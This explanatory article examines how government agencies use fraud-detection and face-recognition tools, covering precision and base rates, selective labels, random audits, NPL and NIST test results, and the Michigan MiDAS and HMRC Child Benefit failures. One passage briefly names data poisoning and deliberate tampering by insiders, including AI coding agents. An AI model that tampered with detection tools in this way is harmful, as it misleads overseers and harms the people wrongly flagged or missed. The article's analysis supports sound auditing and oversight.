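# How far government enforcement agencies can rely on AI detection tools, including tools their own engineers may have compromised

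## What enforcement agencies use AI detection tools for

Tax authorities, benefits offices and police forces have more cases than their staff can examine. A detection tool is software that scores those cases (people, claims, images, firms) by how likely each one is to involve a violation, so that staff can start with the likeliest. Some tools learn their scoring from past cases, while others apply rules that people wrote. The score is only a suggestion about where to look, and a court or tribunal decides whether anyone committed fraud.

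How much an agency should trust the tool's suggestion depends on the software, the records it is given, the people who read the results, and what happens to their conclusions afterwards.

### One claim, from record to decision

A hypothetical benefits agency handles 1,000,000 claims a year. One comes from a warehouse worker who wants help with her rent and whose hours change from week to week. The agency's software combines her application form, the earnings her employer reported, her address history and the dates of her earlier claims into a single row of data. That row may already contain errors, such as a month without wages because her employer filed its payroll late.

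A model then turns the row into a score. The agency's engineers built the model by running a learning program on several years of finished cases, each labelled with the caseworker's conclusion, to find combinations of features that tended to go with overpayments. A score of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1 would mean that her row resembles past rows that caseworkers often found to be wrong, but it wouldn't be evidence about her in the way a forged payslip would be.

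The tool then flags the claim if its score is above a threshold set by the agency. With a threshold of 0.80, the tool flags her claim, but with a threshold of 0.85, the agency pays the same claim as usual. The choice of threshold depends heavily on staffing, since an agency gains little from flags that it has no caseworkers to read.

A flag means that a case deserves attention, not that anyone has been found guilty. A caseworker opens the file, asks for payslips, perhaps phones the employer, and then decides whether the agency should leave the payment alone, correct it, recover money or pass the file to fraud investigators. Officials call this arrangement a "human in the loop" because the software recommends and a person makes the final decision. However, that person normally sees only the cases that the tool has flagged.

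In the last step, the caseworker's conclusion becomes training data for the next version of the model. If the caseworker wrongly recorded an overpayment, the next model is trained on that mistake. Most unflagged claims never get a conclusion because nobody opens them, so the agency learns mostly about the kinds of claim its tool already flags.

Four quantities describe how well the flagging works:

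- The base rate is the share of all cases that really are violations.
- The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the tool flags.
- Recall is the share of real violations that the tool flags. A violation that it misses is a false negative.
- Precision is the share of flags that are real violations.

Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also flags more honest claimants, so higher recall usually means lower precision. People often call both precision and the false positive rate "accuracy", which is harmful when violations are rare, because most flagged claimants can then be honest even if the false positive rate is low.

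### Rules, learned models and language models

Plenty of fraud detection involves no AI. Sterling Thomas, chief scientist at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, described one example to a House subcommittee on 13 January 2026 (Thomas, 2026, *Fraud and Improper Payments*). The Small Business Administration screened every loan it had backed under the pandemic Paycheck Protection Program before September 2020, using a fixed-rule tool that looked for indicators. It identified $4.7 billion in loans that had gone to ineligible recipients or that borrowers had used for unauthorised purposes. GAO also matched the names of people receiving a health-insurance tax credit against death records. Its preliminary count was more than 58,000 dead recipients, about 0.4 per cent of the 2023 total, and in 7,000 cases the reported death came before enrolment.

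When a rule of this sort fails, an auditor can see why. If the death record is wrong or the condition is too broad, the tool makes the same mistake about every case that fits. Someone can read the rule and change it.

A learned model can pick up patterns that nobody thought to write down, but the reasons for its results are encoded in a large set of numbers rather than stated in words. It makes mistakes when the past cases it learned from were misleading or when new cases stop resembling them. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC), a federal body that oversaw more than $5 trillion of relief spending, has built a model of this type, which it calls a "fraud prevention engine." Federal News Network reported from the same January hearing that PRAC trained the engine on over 5 million pandemic relief applications, and that it can review 20,000 applications a second and flag anomalies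 before any money goes out.

The Small Business Administration has used a machine learning model for nearly the opposite purpose, to clear flagged loans, so an error lets suspicious cases go. According to Thomas, from November 2020 a tool that the agency set up with a contractor rated borrowers' requests for loan forgiveness by fraud risk, and cleared batches of loans that automated screening had flagged but that now looked low-risk.

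The closest real counterpart to the invented agency is the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported on 19 November 2026 that the department is testing a machine-learning model to help choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check that a claim is paid correctly. Using a model for this is new. In December 2024 a minister told Parliament that the department used no algorithmic risk scoring to select those reviews, according to the answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024).

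The department's public descriptions need careful reading. On 9 October 2026, about six weeks before the November report, an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, what proportion the department had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The department replied on 22 October, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it gave none of the figures. This is consistent with the trial only because a review is not formally a fraud investigation and a member of staff stands between the two. The distinction may matter little to a claimant who has to produce the paperwork, but it matters to anyone judging the tool, because they could have used the missing figures to work out its precision.

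The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the scheme, puts the share of reviews that find a payment error at 21 per cent, as IBTimes UK reported. Presumably most of those reviews predate the trial, so the figure gives some indication of what the model has to beat. Tech Monitor's *DWP’s fraud and error checking AI still displaying signs of bias* reports that an MP asked in 2023 why the department should pay for a targeting project that turned up incorrect claims at the same rate as random sampling, about 30 per cent. The responsible official replied that AI could get a "higher hit rate". The trial ought to establish whether this model does, because a tool that picks cases no better than random sampling adds cost without benefit.

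Tax authorities score returns much as benefits agencies score claims, and some did so decades before the current interest in AI. A flag on a return is a suggestion to audit it. Police face-matching software converts a face from an image, such as a CCTV still, into a string of numbers, measures how close that string is to the one for each photograph in a database, and returns the nearest matches as candidates. Its threshold is a degree of similarity, and a false positive is a different person who looks similar.

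General language models, the technology behind chatbots, are a third kind of tool and are new to enforcement. They read documents and answer questions about them in ordinary prose, without having been trained on an agency's past cases. In May 2026 the Associated Press reported that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) would use ChatGPT and other AI tools to continually analyse audit reports from all 50 states. States, charities and universities that spend at least $1 million of federal money a year must file these audits. The official in charge, Gustav Chiarello, said of past audits that "no one does anything about it". HHS announced an analysis of at least five years of audit history and warned that it could withhold payments from grantees who leave problems unresolved, or terminate their awards.

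A language model can omit a finding or report one that the document doesn't contain, and its answer can change when someone rewords the question. A wrong summary reads as smoothly as a right one. When the Associated Press asked about safeguards against mistakes, Chiarello said officials were evaluating public reports, not uncovering new information. Using public reports helps a little, because a state that receives an unjust letter can check it against the original audit. But Chiarello's answer only explains where the information comes from. Someone still has to compare the two, preferably before the letter goes out.

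### The official case for the tools

Officials begin with the size of the losses from fraud, which GAO estimates cost the US federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year, based on data for 2018 to 2022. GAO's April testimony, *Combating Fraud* (2026), repeats the estimate and describes it as covering direct financial losses. The estimate is a rough guide to the cost of fraud in an ordinary year, because the top of the range is more than twice the bottom and the period includes the pandemic programmes.

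Estimates of fraud often appear beside estimates of improper payments, which measure something different. Improper payments are those an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount, and the official estimates also count payments with too little documentation to tell whether they were proper. The estimated total for 2025 was $185.8 billion, according to Global Government Forum's *US federal agencies’ estimated improper payments rose to $186bn in 2025*. Fraud requires wilful misrepresentation. A payroll mismatch can show that a payment was wrong, but it can't by itself show that anyone lied, so a model trained on such mismatches learns to find errors, even if the agency calls it a fraud model.

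AI tools may also find fraud that people checking applications by hand would miss. PRAC found one scheme in which 100 applicants filed 450 applications across 24 states and obtained $2.6 million. A caseworker reading one application at a time would be unlikely to notice the connection, but software that compares all of them may find it quickly. Early detection also matters because stopping a payment is cheaper than recovering it, which Thomas called avoiding "pay-and-chase". PRAC's executive director, Ken Dieffenbach, told the subcommittee that the fraud prevention engine would have flagged "at least tens of billions of dollars" in fraudulent claims if it had existed at the start of the pandemic.

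That last claim deserves some caution because PRAC trained the engine on applications to the pandemic programmes, so it would naturally look good at detecting pandemic fraud. Nobody had those applications to train on when the pandemic began. The figure also leaves out the honest applicants whom the engine would have flagged.

The Treasury's evidence was mostly about data. Its Do Not Pay service lets agencies check a payee against lists of dead or otherwise ineligible people. Renata Miskell, a Treasury official, said that the service was underused and lacked the authority to consult key federal databases. In FedScoop's *Government needs more agency buy-in to fight fraud with tech, officials say* (2026), she explains that the Treasury receives tax and Social Security numbers with payment requests but cannot verify them. Fixing this would take legal authority and database connections, not a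 learned model. The $4.7 billion in suspect loans was also found without one, using a set of rules. The fraud estimates are a strong reason to check payments better, but a weaker reason to use any particular kind of software.

There is less direct evidence on how much learned models save. The DWP has used one since 2021 to flag risky requests for advances, which are loans against a first Universal Credit payment. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the department's then permanent secretary told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 requests that staff rejected after reviewing them. That is roughly £700 a request at most. He credited the department's wider control improvements with preventing considerably more. The department says Targeted Case Reviews have saved £1.7 billion, and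 for at least part of that time no algorithm was scoring the claims. The programmes differ too much in size to compare fairly, but most of the savings so far seem to have come from people checking claims.

The Public Accounts Committee, a group of British MPs that scrutinises government spending, puts UK losses to fraud and error at £55 billion to £81 billion a year. The government says data analytics could save up to £6 billion of that annually, but the committee does not believe that all public bodies can deliver this, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026). Outsiders can check little of this. The government's public register of algorithmic tools held 125 records in March 2026, and 11 mentioned fraud.

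GAO supports the technology but has also warned about its limits. "Garbage in, garbage out", Thomas told the subcommittee. If past caseworkers labelled cases wrongly, a model trained on their conclusions will produce false results, and an agency could end up spending more time finding the model's mistakes than it saved by using it. False positives can also delay or deny payments to people who are entitled to them. Thomas recommended using reliable "ground truth" data, meaning cases whose real outcome somebody has established, and having an expert investigator review the tool's output. That investigator can catch false positives but won't see violations the tool missed.

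### Accident, evasion and compromise

Bad labels are one example of accidental failure, which is unintended error caused by data, design, use or changes in the world since training. Evasion happens when the people being policed change their behaviour, or what they put on the form, so that the tool misses them. The DWP keeps some of its model's criteria confidential to protect the integrity of the benefit system, presumably from evasion. Compromise is a deliberate, hidden change to the tool, its data or its settings that serves someone's interest. Insiders are best placed to make such a change. An insider is anyone with legitimate access to the tool, including employees, contractors, suppliers and now AI agents that write code. Thomas briefly mentions the possibility of compromise in testimony as data poisoning, in which someone changes the training data and so changes how the system behaves.

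Caseworkers can find it impossible to tell whether a detection tool has made an error, been evaded, or been tampered with. Suppose an agency's flags on the staff of one large employer fall to almost zero over a few months. The employer may have changed its payroll format, causing the model to misread everyone's wages. Its workers may have learned from each other which answers trigger a review. Or an engineer at the agency, whose brother owns the firm, may have altered a setting. In each case, the caseworkers could notice only that certain files had stopped arriving.

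## What an accuracy figure says about a flag

A supplier might tell the benefits agency that its tool catches 90 per cent of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of honest ones. If the base rate of fraud is low, most of the claims the tool flags will still be honest, though a caseworker could easily conclude from those figures that a flagged claimant is probably a fraudster.

### From error rates to precision

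Suppose 10,000 of the agency's 1,000,000 claims (1 per cent) are fraudulent and the other 990,000 are honest. With a recall of 90 per cent, the tool flags 9,000 of the fraudulent claims. With a false positive rate of 5 per cent, it also flags 49,500 honest ones. Caseworkers therefore receive 58,500 flags, of which 9,000 are correct, so precision is about 15 per cent and 11 of every 13 flagged claims are honest.

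Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer for any set of rates:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The part before the division sign is the share of all claims that are both fraudulent and flagged. The part after it adds the honest claims that the tool also flags. In the example, that is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0495), or 0.154. Small changes in the inputs can move the result a long way:

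| Base rate | Recall | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.5% | 9,000 | 4,950 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |

The calculation is sometimes easier in odds. Before the tool runs, the odds that a claim is fraudulent are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies those odds by recall divided by the false positive rate, which is 90 ÷ 5, or 18, so the new odds are 18 to 99, a precision of about 15 per cent. Better recall does little for precision because recall is already 90 per cent. Catching every fraud would raise precision only to 17 per cent, whereas cutting the false positive rate from 5 to 0.5 per cent would raise it to 65 per cent.

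Accuracy in the everyday sense, the share of all claims that the tool classifies correctly, is close to useless here. A tool that never flagged anybody would be 99 per cent accurate, which is higher than the 95 per cent for the tool in the first row.

Most of a tool's flags can be correct even when the base rate is low, if false positives are rare enough. In live face recognition, police point cameras at a street and software compares each passer-by with a watchlist of wanted people. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, a precision of 99.5 per cent. The false positive rate was 0.0003 per cent, which implies that the cameras scanned over 3 million faces and about one in 1,600 produced a correct alert. Wanted people were probably rarer in that crowd than fraud is in the invented agency,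 but the false positive rate was more than 10,000 times lower. These figures don't measure recall, because nobody counted the wanted people who walked past without an alert.

### What moving the threshold trades

An agency can't choose recall and the false positive rate separately, because the threshold sets both. Suppose the tool has the rates in the first row at a threshold of 0.80, and that at 0.85 its recall falls to 70 per cent and its false positive rate to 1 per cent. It would then flag 7,000 fraudulent claims and 9,900 honest ones, and precision would be 41 per cent. Raising the threshold would spare 39,600 honest people a review but let 2,000 more fraudulent claims through.

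Those two differences come from the claims that score between 0.80 and 0.85. About 5 per cent of these claims are fraudulent (2,000 of 41,600). The warehouse worker's claim, at 0.83, is in that band. A caseworker who knew only that 15 per cent of flagged claims are fraudulent would think hers about three times as likely to be fraudulent as her score suggests. Precision is an average over all flags, and those just above the threshold are normally the least likely to be correct.

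Whether 15 per cent is good enough depends on what the agency does next. If it phones each flagged claimant, it makes six or seven calls for each fraudulent claim in the pile. At 20 minutes a call, that is a little over two hours of work, and an honest claimant loses 20 minutes. If it instead stops payment at the flag, it cuts off 5.5 honest claimants for every fraudulent one, and some of them will miss their rent. Acting on a flag is worthwhile only if

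precision × benefit of acting on a real violation > (1 − precision) × harm of acting on an innocent case

With a precision of 15 per cent, the benefit of acting on a correct flag has to be more than 5.5 times the harm of acting on a false one. A phone call passes this test easily if it helps to distinguish honest claimants from dishonest ones. Stopping payment probably fails it, because the agency can pay the money back later but can't undo an eviction. An agency that wants to do both should set a separate, much higher bar for stopping payment.

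NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes a similar distinction in its face recognition tests. It treats accuracy measured without a threshold as the relevant measure for police investigations after a crime, where a person examines a list of candidates. It recommends measuring accuracy with a threshold for uses such as aircraft boarding, where false positives must be rare and staff seldom step in.

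### Why agencies often don't know their own error rates

The calculations so far assume that someone knows which claims are fraudulent, but nobody investigates most of the unflagged ones. Caseworkers can check the 58,500 flagged claims and find that 9,000 are fraudulent, which gives the agency the tool's precision. They learn nothing this way about the other 941,500 claims. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. The cases with known outcomes are not a fair sample, because somebody selected them for investigation.

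Suppose there were actually 30,000 fraudulent claims, and the extra 20,000 were of a kind the model had never learned to recognise. Recall would be 30 per cent instead of 90, but the caseworkers would still see the same 9,000 true flags and 49,500 false ones. Testing the model on old cases might not reveal the problem either, because the agency's earlier selection methods may have missed the same kind of fraud.

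A model trained on past enforcement records can also rate one group as more dishonest than another when it isn't. Imagine two groups of 100,000 claimants, each with 1,000 frauds. Caseworkers opened 10 per cent of the files in the first group and found 100 frauds. They opened 2 per cent in the second and found 20. If the engineers label every unopened file as honest, the first group appears to be five times as fraudulent. The new model then directs more caseworkers to that group, they find more fraud there, and next year's data seem to confirm the pattern. Training only on opened files would avoid this particular mistake only if caseworkers had picked the files at random within each group, which they normally don't.

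Even an agency that once measured its tool properly has to keep measuring, because the tool's accuracy can change. Employers change their payroll software, legislators change the eligibility rules, and a recession brings in claimants unlike those in the training data. If fraud fell to 0.1 per cent of claims and the tool stayed the same, precision would drop below 2 per cent and caseworkers would soon complain about wasted reviews. But a new kind of fraud that the tool never flagged could lower recall without giving anyone a reason to complain, because precision could stay at 15 per cent.

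### Random audits

The remedy is to investigate some randomly chosen cases, whatever the tool's score. Suppose the agency draws a random sample of 1,000 unflagged claims and examines each one fully. If the tool has missed 1,000 frauds in total, the agency should find about one of them. If the tool has missed 21,000, the agency should find about 22. Even a sample this small is enough to distinguish a tool with 90 per cent recall from one with 30 per cent.

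A more precise estimate requires auditing more claims. If the agency investigated 10,000 unflagged claims and recall were 90 per cent, it would expect to find 10 or 11 frauds. Chance variation in so small a count would leave the estimate of recall anywhere between roughly 83 and 95 per cent. Ten thousand full investigations is a lot for an agency that already has 58,500 flags to deal with, and it would put thousands of honest people through a check that nothing in their claims prompted. Random audits also miss any fraud that the investigator can't detect, such as a convincingly forged payslip.

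In 2023 an MP could compare a DWP targeting project with random sampling only because someone had done the random sampling. Without a random sample, an agency can report how many violations its tool found but not whether the tool did better than picking cases at random.

The best-known example is the National Research Program of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. IRS examiners check a random sample of tax returns more thoroughly than in an ordinary audit. The sample includes more returns from some kinds of taxpayer than from others, so statisticians weight the results to represent all taxpayers. The IRS uses the findings to estimate how much tax people fail to report, and to update the formulas that score returns for ordinary audits. The same data can therefore be used to measure how well the scoring works and to improve it. The findings also feed into estimates of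 the tax gap, the difference between taxes owed and taxes paid on time, which GAO's *IRS Priority Recommendations* calls a pressing challenge.

The IRS now has far fewer people to do such work. Its total staff fell from about 103,000 to 77,000 between January and May 2025, according to the Treasury's inspector general for tax, TIGTA (2025). *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*, in the Journal of Accountancy, reports that examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 at the end of fiscal 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, although the earlier figure followed a burst of hiring. These totals don't show how many examiners still work on random audits. But a manager who is short of examiners has an obvious reason to cut random audits first, since most of them recover little money and the harm from cutting them, a scoring formula that nobody can check, appears only years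 later.

### NIST's tests of face recognition

Face recognition is easier to test than fraud detection because the tester can know the right answer in advance. If she has photographed a volunteer herself, she knows whether that person is in the database. She can then measure the hit rate, which is the share of searches for people in the database that find them, and corresponds to recall. She can also measure the false match rate, which is the share of searches for people *not* in the database that return somebody.

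NIST's main set of images for these tests in 2018 held 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people, according to *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018). The photographs were "reasonably well controlled" portraits, while three smaller sets held less controlled pictures. The best algorithms make few errors on portraits. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15 per cent of people at a setting that gave a false match in one of every 1,000 searches for someone who was not in the database.

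The most recent round came out in August 2026. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier whose algorithm British police are due to adopt, announced that it had achieved top performance. Its announcement gives rankings but no error rates, so a buyer can use it to choose between suppliers but not to estimate how many false matches to expect.

Even careful tests contain mistakes. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) reports that every algorithm's measured miss rate fell when NIST removed faulty images from its test set. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which collects results by age, sex and race, warns that misses depend strongly on image quality. Some of the apparent difference in miss rates between two groups may therefore come from how they were photographed.

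False matches depend on the size and make-up of the database. For a person in group *i*, NIST (2022) gives the approximation

false match rate for a search ≈ Σ (chance of a false match with one person in group *j*) × (number of people in group *j*)

where the sum runs over all the groups in the database. The approximation holds while the result is small. If the chance of a false match with any one stranger is one in 10 million, a search of 180,000 photographs gives a false match about 2 per cent of the time, and a search of 1,000,000 does so about 10 per cent of the time. The algorithm and the threshold are the same in both cases. A false match rate without a database size is therefore as incomplete as a recall figure without a base rate.

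### What the National Physical Laboratory found

The UK's measurement institute has tested the software that British police use to compare pictures of unknown suspects with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Officers make around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), using an algorithm from the German company Cognitec.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) sets out the test. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and police cadets, and hid them among about 180,000 real custody images, balanced by sex and between Asian, Black and white people. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whom it had left out. Without a threshold, the right person came top in all but three of the first group of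 searches. But with no threshold a search always returns somebody, even when the right person isn't there, so the laboratory repeated the analysis at five settings:

| Threshold | Hit rate | False match rate, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
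| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.75 raises the hit rate by two percentage points and multiplies false matches by about 65. False matches are also spread very unevenly across groups. At 0.80, searches for Black women gave false matches 9.9 per cent of the time, against 0.4 per cent for Black men and 0.1 per cent for white women. With only 60 Black women in the test, the true figure could plausibly be from 5 to 15 per cent, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches, but hit rates then differed by group, at 98 per cent for Asian volunteers, 91 for white and 87 for Black.

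A false match in these searches harms someone whose custody photograph resembles the suspect. The laboratory therefore also estimated who would wrongly top the list if the mix of suspects followed arrest figures. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would make up 27 per cent of those people and white men 29 per cent, though in those arrest figures Asian men account for about 7 per cent of arrests and white men for 69 per cent.

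The Home Office says that the algorithm finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches "at the operational setting", and that bias arises "in a limited set of circumstances". Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that it has refused to disclose the setting. The hit rate in the table was only 97.4 per cent at 0.85, so the operational setting is probably around 0.80 or lower, where false matches are common and unequal.

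In autumn 2024, after early results from the laboratory, police chiefs raised the threshold, and the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change within weeks. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 per cent of the correct matches. If police pictures score like the laboratory's, most of the matches that disappeared must have been false. If the missing matches were mostly correct, police pictures score much worse than the laboratory's, and the 99 per cent doesn't apply to them. The explanation may be a mixture of the two.

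In its defence, Cognitec told Biometric Update (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*) that police use an old version of its software, 5.5 rather than the current 5.9, and that upgrades have greatly reduced the bias.

### A perfect score

The Home Office has chosen a replacement from Idemia, which the laboratory tested on the same volunteers. Idemia's algorithm uses a different scoring scale. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) reports that at any threshold from 3052 to 3981, the algorithm found every volunteer who was in the database and returned nobody for those who were not. There were therefore no differences between groups within that range, but differences reappeared outside it. At a threshold strict enough to reduce hits to 95 per cent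 overall, the tool found 90 per cent of Black women and 95 per cent of Black men.

This is much better than the old algorithm, but the "100 per cent" figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. The laboratory identified the perfect range after seeing the scores, and different pictures might not leave the same gap. The test produced no false matches in 3,914 searches, but the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,300, and perhaps higher, because the searches reused the same 401 faces. The national database is also about 100 times larger than the one in the test. If false matches increase with database size as NIST's formula predicts, a rate too low for this test to detect could still affect several per cent of real searches. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that police should get the new algorithm in 2027.

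### Tests on a real street

The National Physical Laboratory tested live recognition in conditions closer to those in the field. During five real police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022, volunteers walked repeatedly through the crowd past the cameras, and staff scanned a badge after each walk. The laboratory later ran an algorithm from the Israeli company Corsight over the saved video, as described in its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). Because the laboratory knew who had walked past and when, it could measure recall, which cannot be calculated from the Metropolitan Police's own alerts.

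At a threshold of 55, which some forces have used, the tool recognised volunteers on 89 per cent of their walks. The rate varied by place and day, from 84 per cent on one day in Oxford Street to 93 per cent at Piccadilly Circus. It varied slightly less between demographic groups, from 86 per cent for white men to 94 per cent for Black men.

With a watchlist of 180,000 faces, false alerts occurred on 0.17 per cent of walks. The laboratory scaled this rate down to one in 5,700 for a watchlist of 18,000 and one in 57,000 for 1,800, but measured neither. It found no statistically significant difference between groups at this threshold and judged the tool equitable, though it acknowledged that seven false alerts, from three people, were too few to reveal a difference. Its averages imply that one Black woman set off five of the seven. Someone who resembles a face on the watchlist may be stopped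 repeatedly, which an average of one in 5,700 does not show.

At the lower threshold of 50, the differences were significant. With a watchlist of 18,000, the laboratory expected about one false alert for every 375 Black women passing, well above the police guideline of one in 1,000 for most uses. Essex Police, which uses Corsight's software, has reported a single false match in 383,000 scans, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. A small watchlist and a strict threshold could produce that figure, which doesn't measure how many wanted people the cameras missed.

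### Laboratory pictures and police pictures

The street videos came from bright, sunny days, and the laboratory asked volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached. The database searches had even easier conditions, with every face in focus and about 200 pixels between the eyes, and photographers retook any blurred pictures. Police searches start from CCTV, doorbells, dashcams and social media. UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition* reports that inspectors found officers submitting blurred photographs and frames with several faces. Poor pictures certainly cause misses, but it is less settled whether they also cause more false matches. Grother raises this as an open question in slides that contrast sharp mugshots with low-resolution passport photographs and video.

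Police could answer much of this from their own searches if they recorded what happened afterwards. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* describes a 2026 inspection that found forces often lacked the information to judge how well they used the tool. Forces are supposed to audit 1 per cent of their search records. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that two forces had audited the required number and ten had audited more, while 22 sent incomplete figures or none, seven had no auditor, and two had auditors without access to the database. One per cent of a year's searches is about 3,000. If forces chose those searches at random and found out whether each match was the right person, they could estimate the tool's real precision to within a few percentage points.

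## How tools fail by accident, and why human review misses it

An agency that uses a detection tool on real people doesn't know the right answer before each search, as the National Physical Laboratory's testers did. It can go for months without noticing that a rule is wrong, that two sets of records are incompatible, or that officers have stopped checking what the software suggests. Most agencies rely on their own staff to catch such errors. In several of the best-documented failures, those staff were in place but still missed thousands of wrong flags.

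### One wrong rule, applied to everyone

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to decide whether people had lied to get unemployment benefits. MiDAS applied fixed rules and was not trained on past cases. It ran without human backup until August 2015 and re-examined cases from as early as 2007, according to Government Technology, a US trade magazine. No caseworker reviewed its flags before the agency imposed penalties, so a flag was itself a finding of fraud.

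The system produced 53,633 such findings, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the agency and the US Department of Labor later re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965 (93 per cent).

One rule caused much of the harm. The agency had wage totals for each quarter and spread them evenly over the weeks. A cook who earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other seven, would appear to have earned $600 in each of the 13 weeks, including those for which he truthfully reported no pay. Unemployment insurance exists for people who lose their jobs, but this rule could make anyone who lost one partway through a quarter look like a liar.

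The agency also reviewed about 28,000 fraud findings in which its staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5 per cent, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). It traced 72 per cent of the reversals to averaged wages, a practice that the Department of Labor had since disallowed. The error rate was well below 93 per cent, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but it was still very high. The averaging suggests why staff missed so many errors, since an official who opens a file full of averaged wages sees the same false evidence of work that the rule used.

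Some of the reversals may have let off people who had lied. The agency reversed an averaged case unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown, and employers often didn't, so a reversal could mean only that nobody could prove fraud. By August 2017 the agency had reviewed more than 62,000 cases in which people had accepted a penalty without appealing. It reversed about 44,000 and was refunding $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). An agency that took the lack of appeals as a sign of accuracy would have been wrong about most of these cases.

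### Records that don't fit together

Many fraud checks work by data linkage, which means joining records about the same person that different organisations collected for different purposes. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose it, and some don't report the move. In 2024 HMRC began sending lists of claimants to the Home Office. The Home Office compared them with airline passenger records, without using a machine-learning model, and returned the names of those who seemed to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more.

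The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) traces the errors to two flaws in the data. First, airlines send passenger details before departure, so the records include people who cancelled or missed the flight. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* gives the example of a family whose child had a seizure at departure. Second, HMRC used data on flights alone, so a parent looked like an emigrant if they flew out and came home by ferry, or flew from Northern Ireland and came back through the Republic and over the land border.

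HMRC knew that the travel records had gaps, so experienced staff checked the matches in its pilot. They looked up each claimant in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages, and dropped anyone who seemed to have a continuing job in the UK. This removed 527 of 4,183 matches. HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656 and judged 61 per cent of them ineligible.

HMRC then expanded the scheme. The experienced staff weren't free in time for the August 2025 start, so HMRC used temporary staff. It decided the PAYE check was too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. The Home Office search also covered five years instead of 12 months, an unplanned change that HMRC noticed only after the expansion had begun. By the end of October, staff had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. For trips to most European countries, claimants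 received a 14-page form with 73 questions.

In a letter to MPs, HMRC's chief executive reported that about 14,400 claimants were eligible and 9,300, or 39 per cent, were not (Marks, 2026). In Northern Ireland 744 of the 826 claimants were eligible.

These counts don't reliably separate honest parents from dishonest ones. HMRC ends payments to people who don't reply, so the 9,300 may include eligible parents who never saw the letter. The opposite error is also possible, because HMRC started accepting confirmation by telephone once the problems came to light, which the National Audit Office thinks probably lowered the standard of proof. The running totals were even less reliable, because eligible claimants' cases tended to close first. The ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8 per cent at the end of November 2025 to 41 per cent by February. Marks reports that almost half of the cases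 closed under a revised process were ineligible, but this is weak evidence of improvement because HMRC had closed only about 650 of nearly 4,100.

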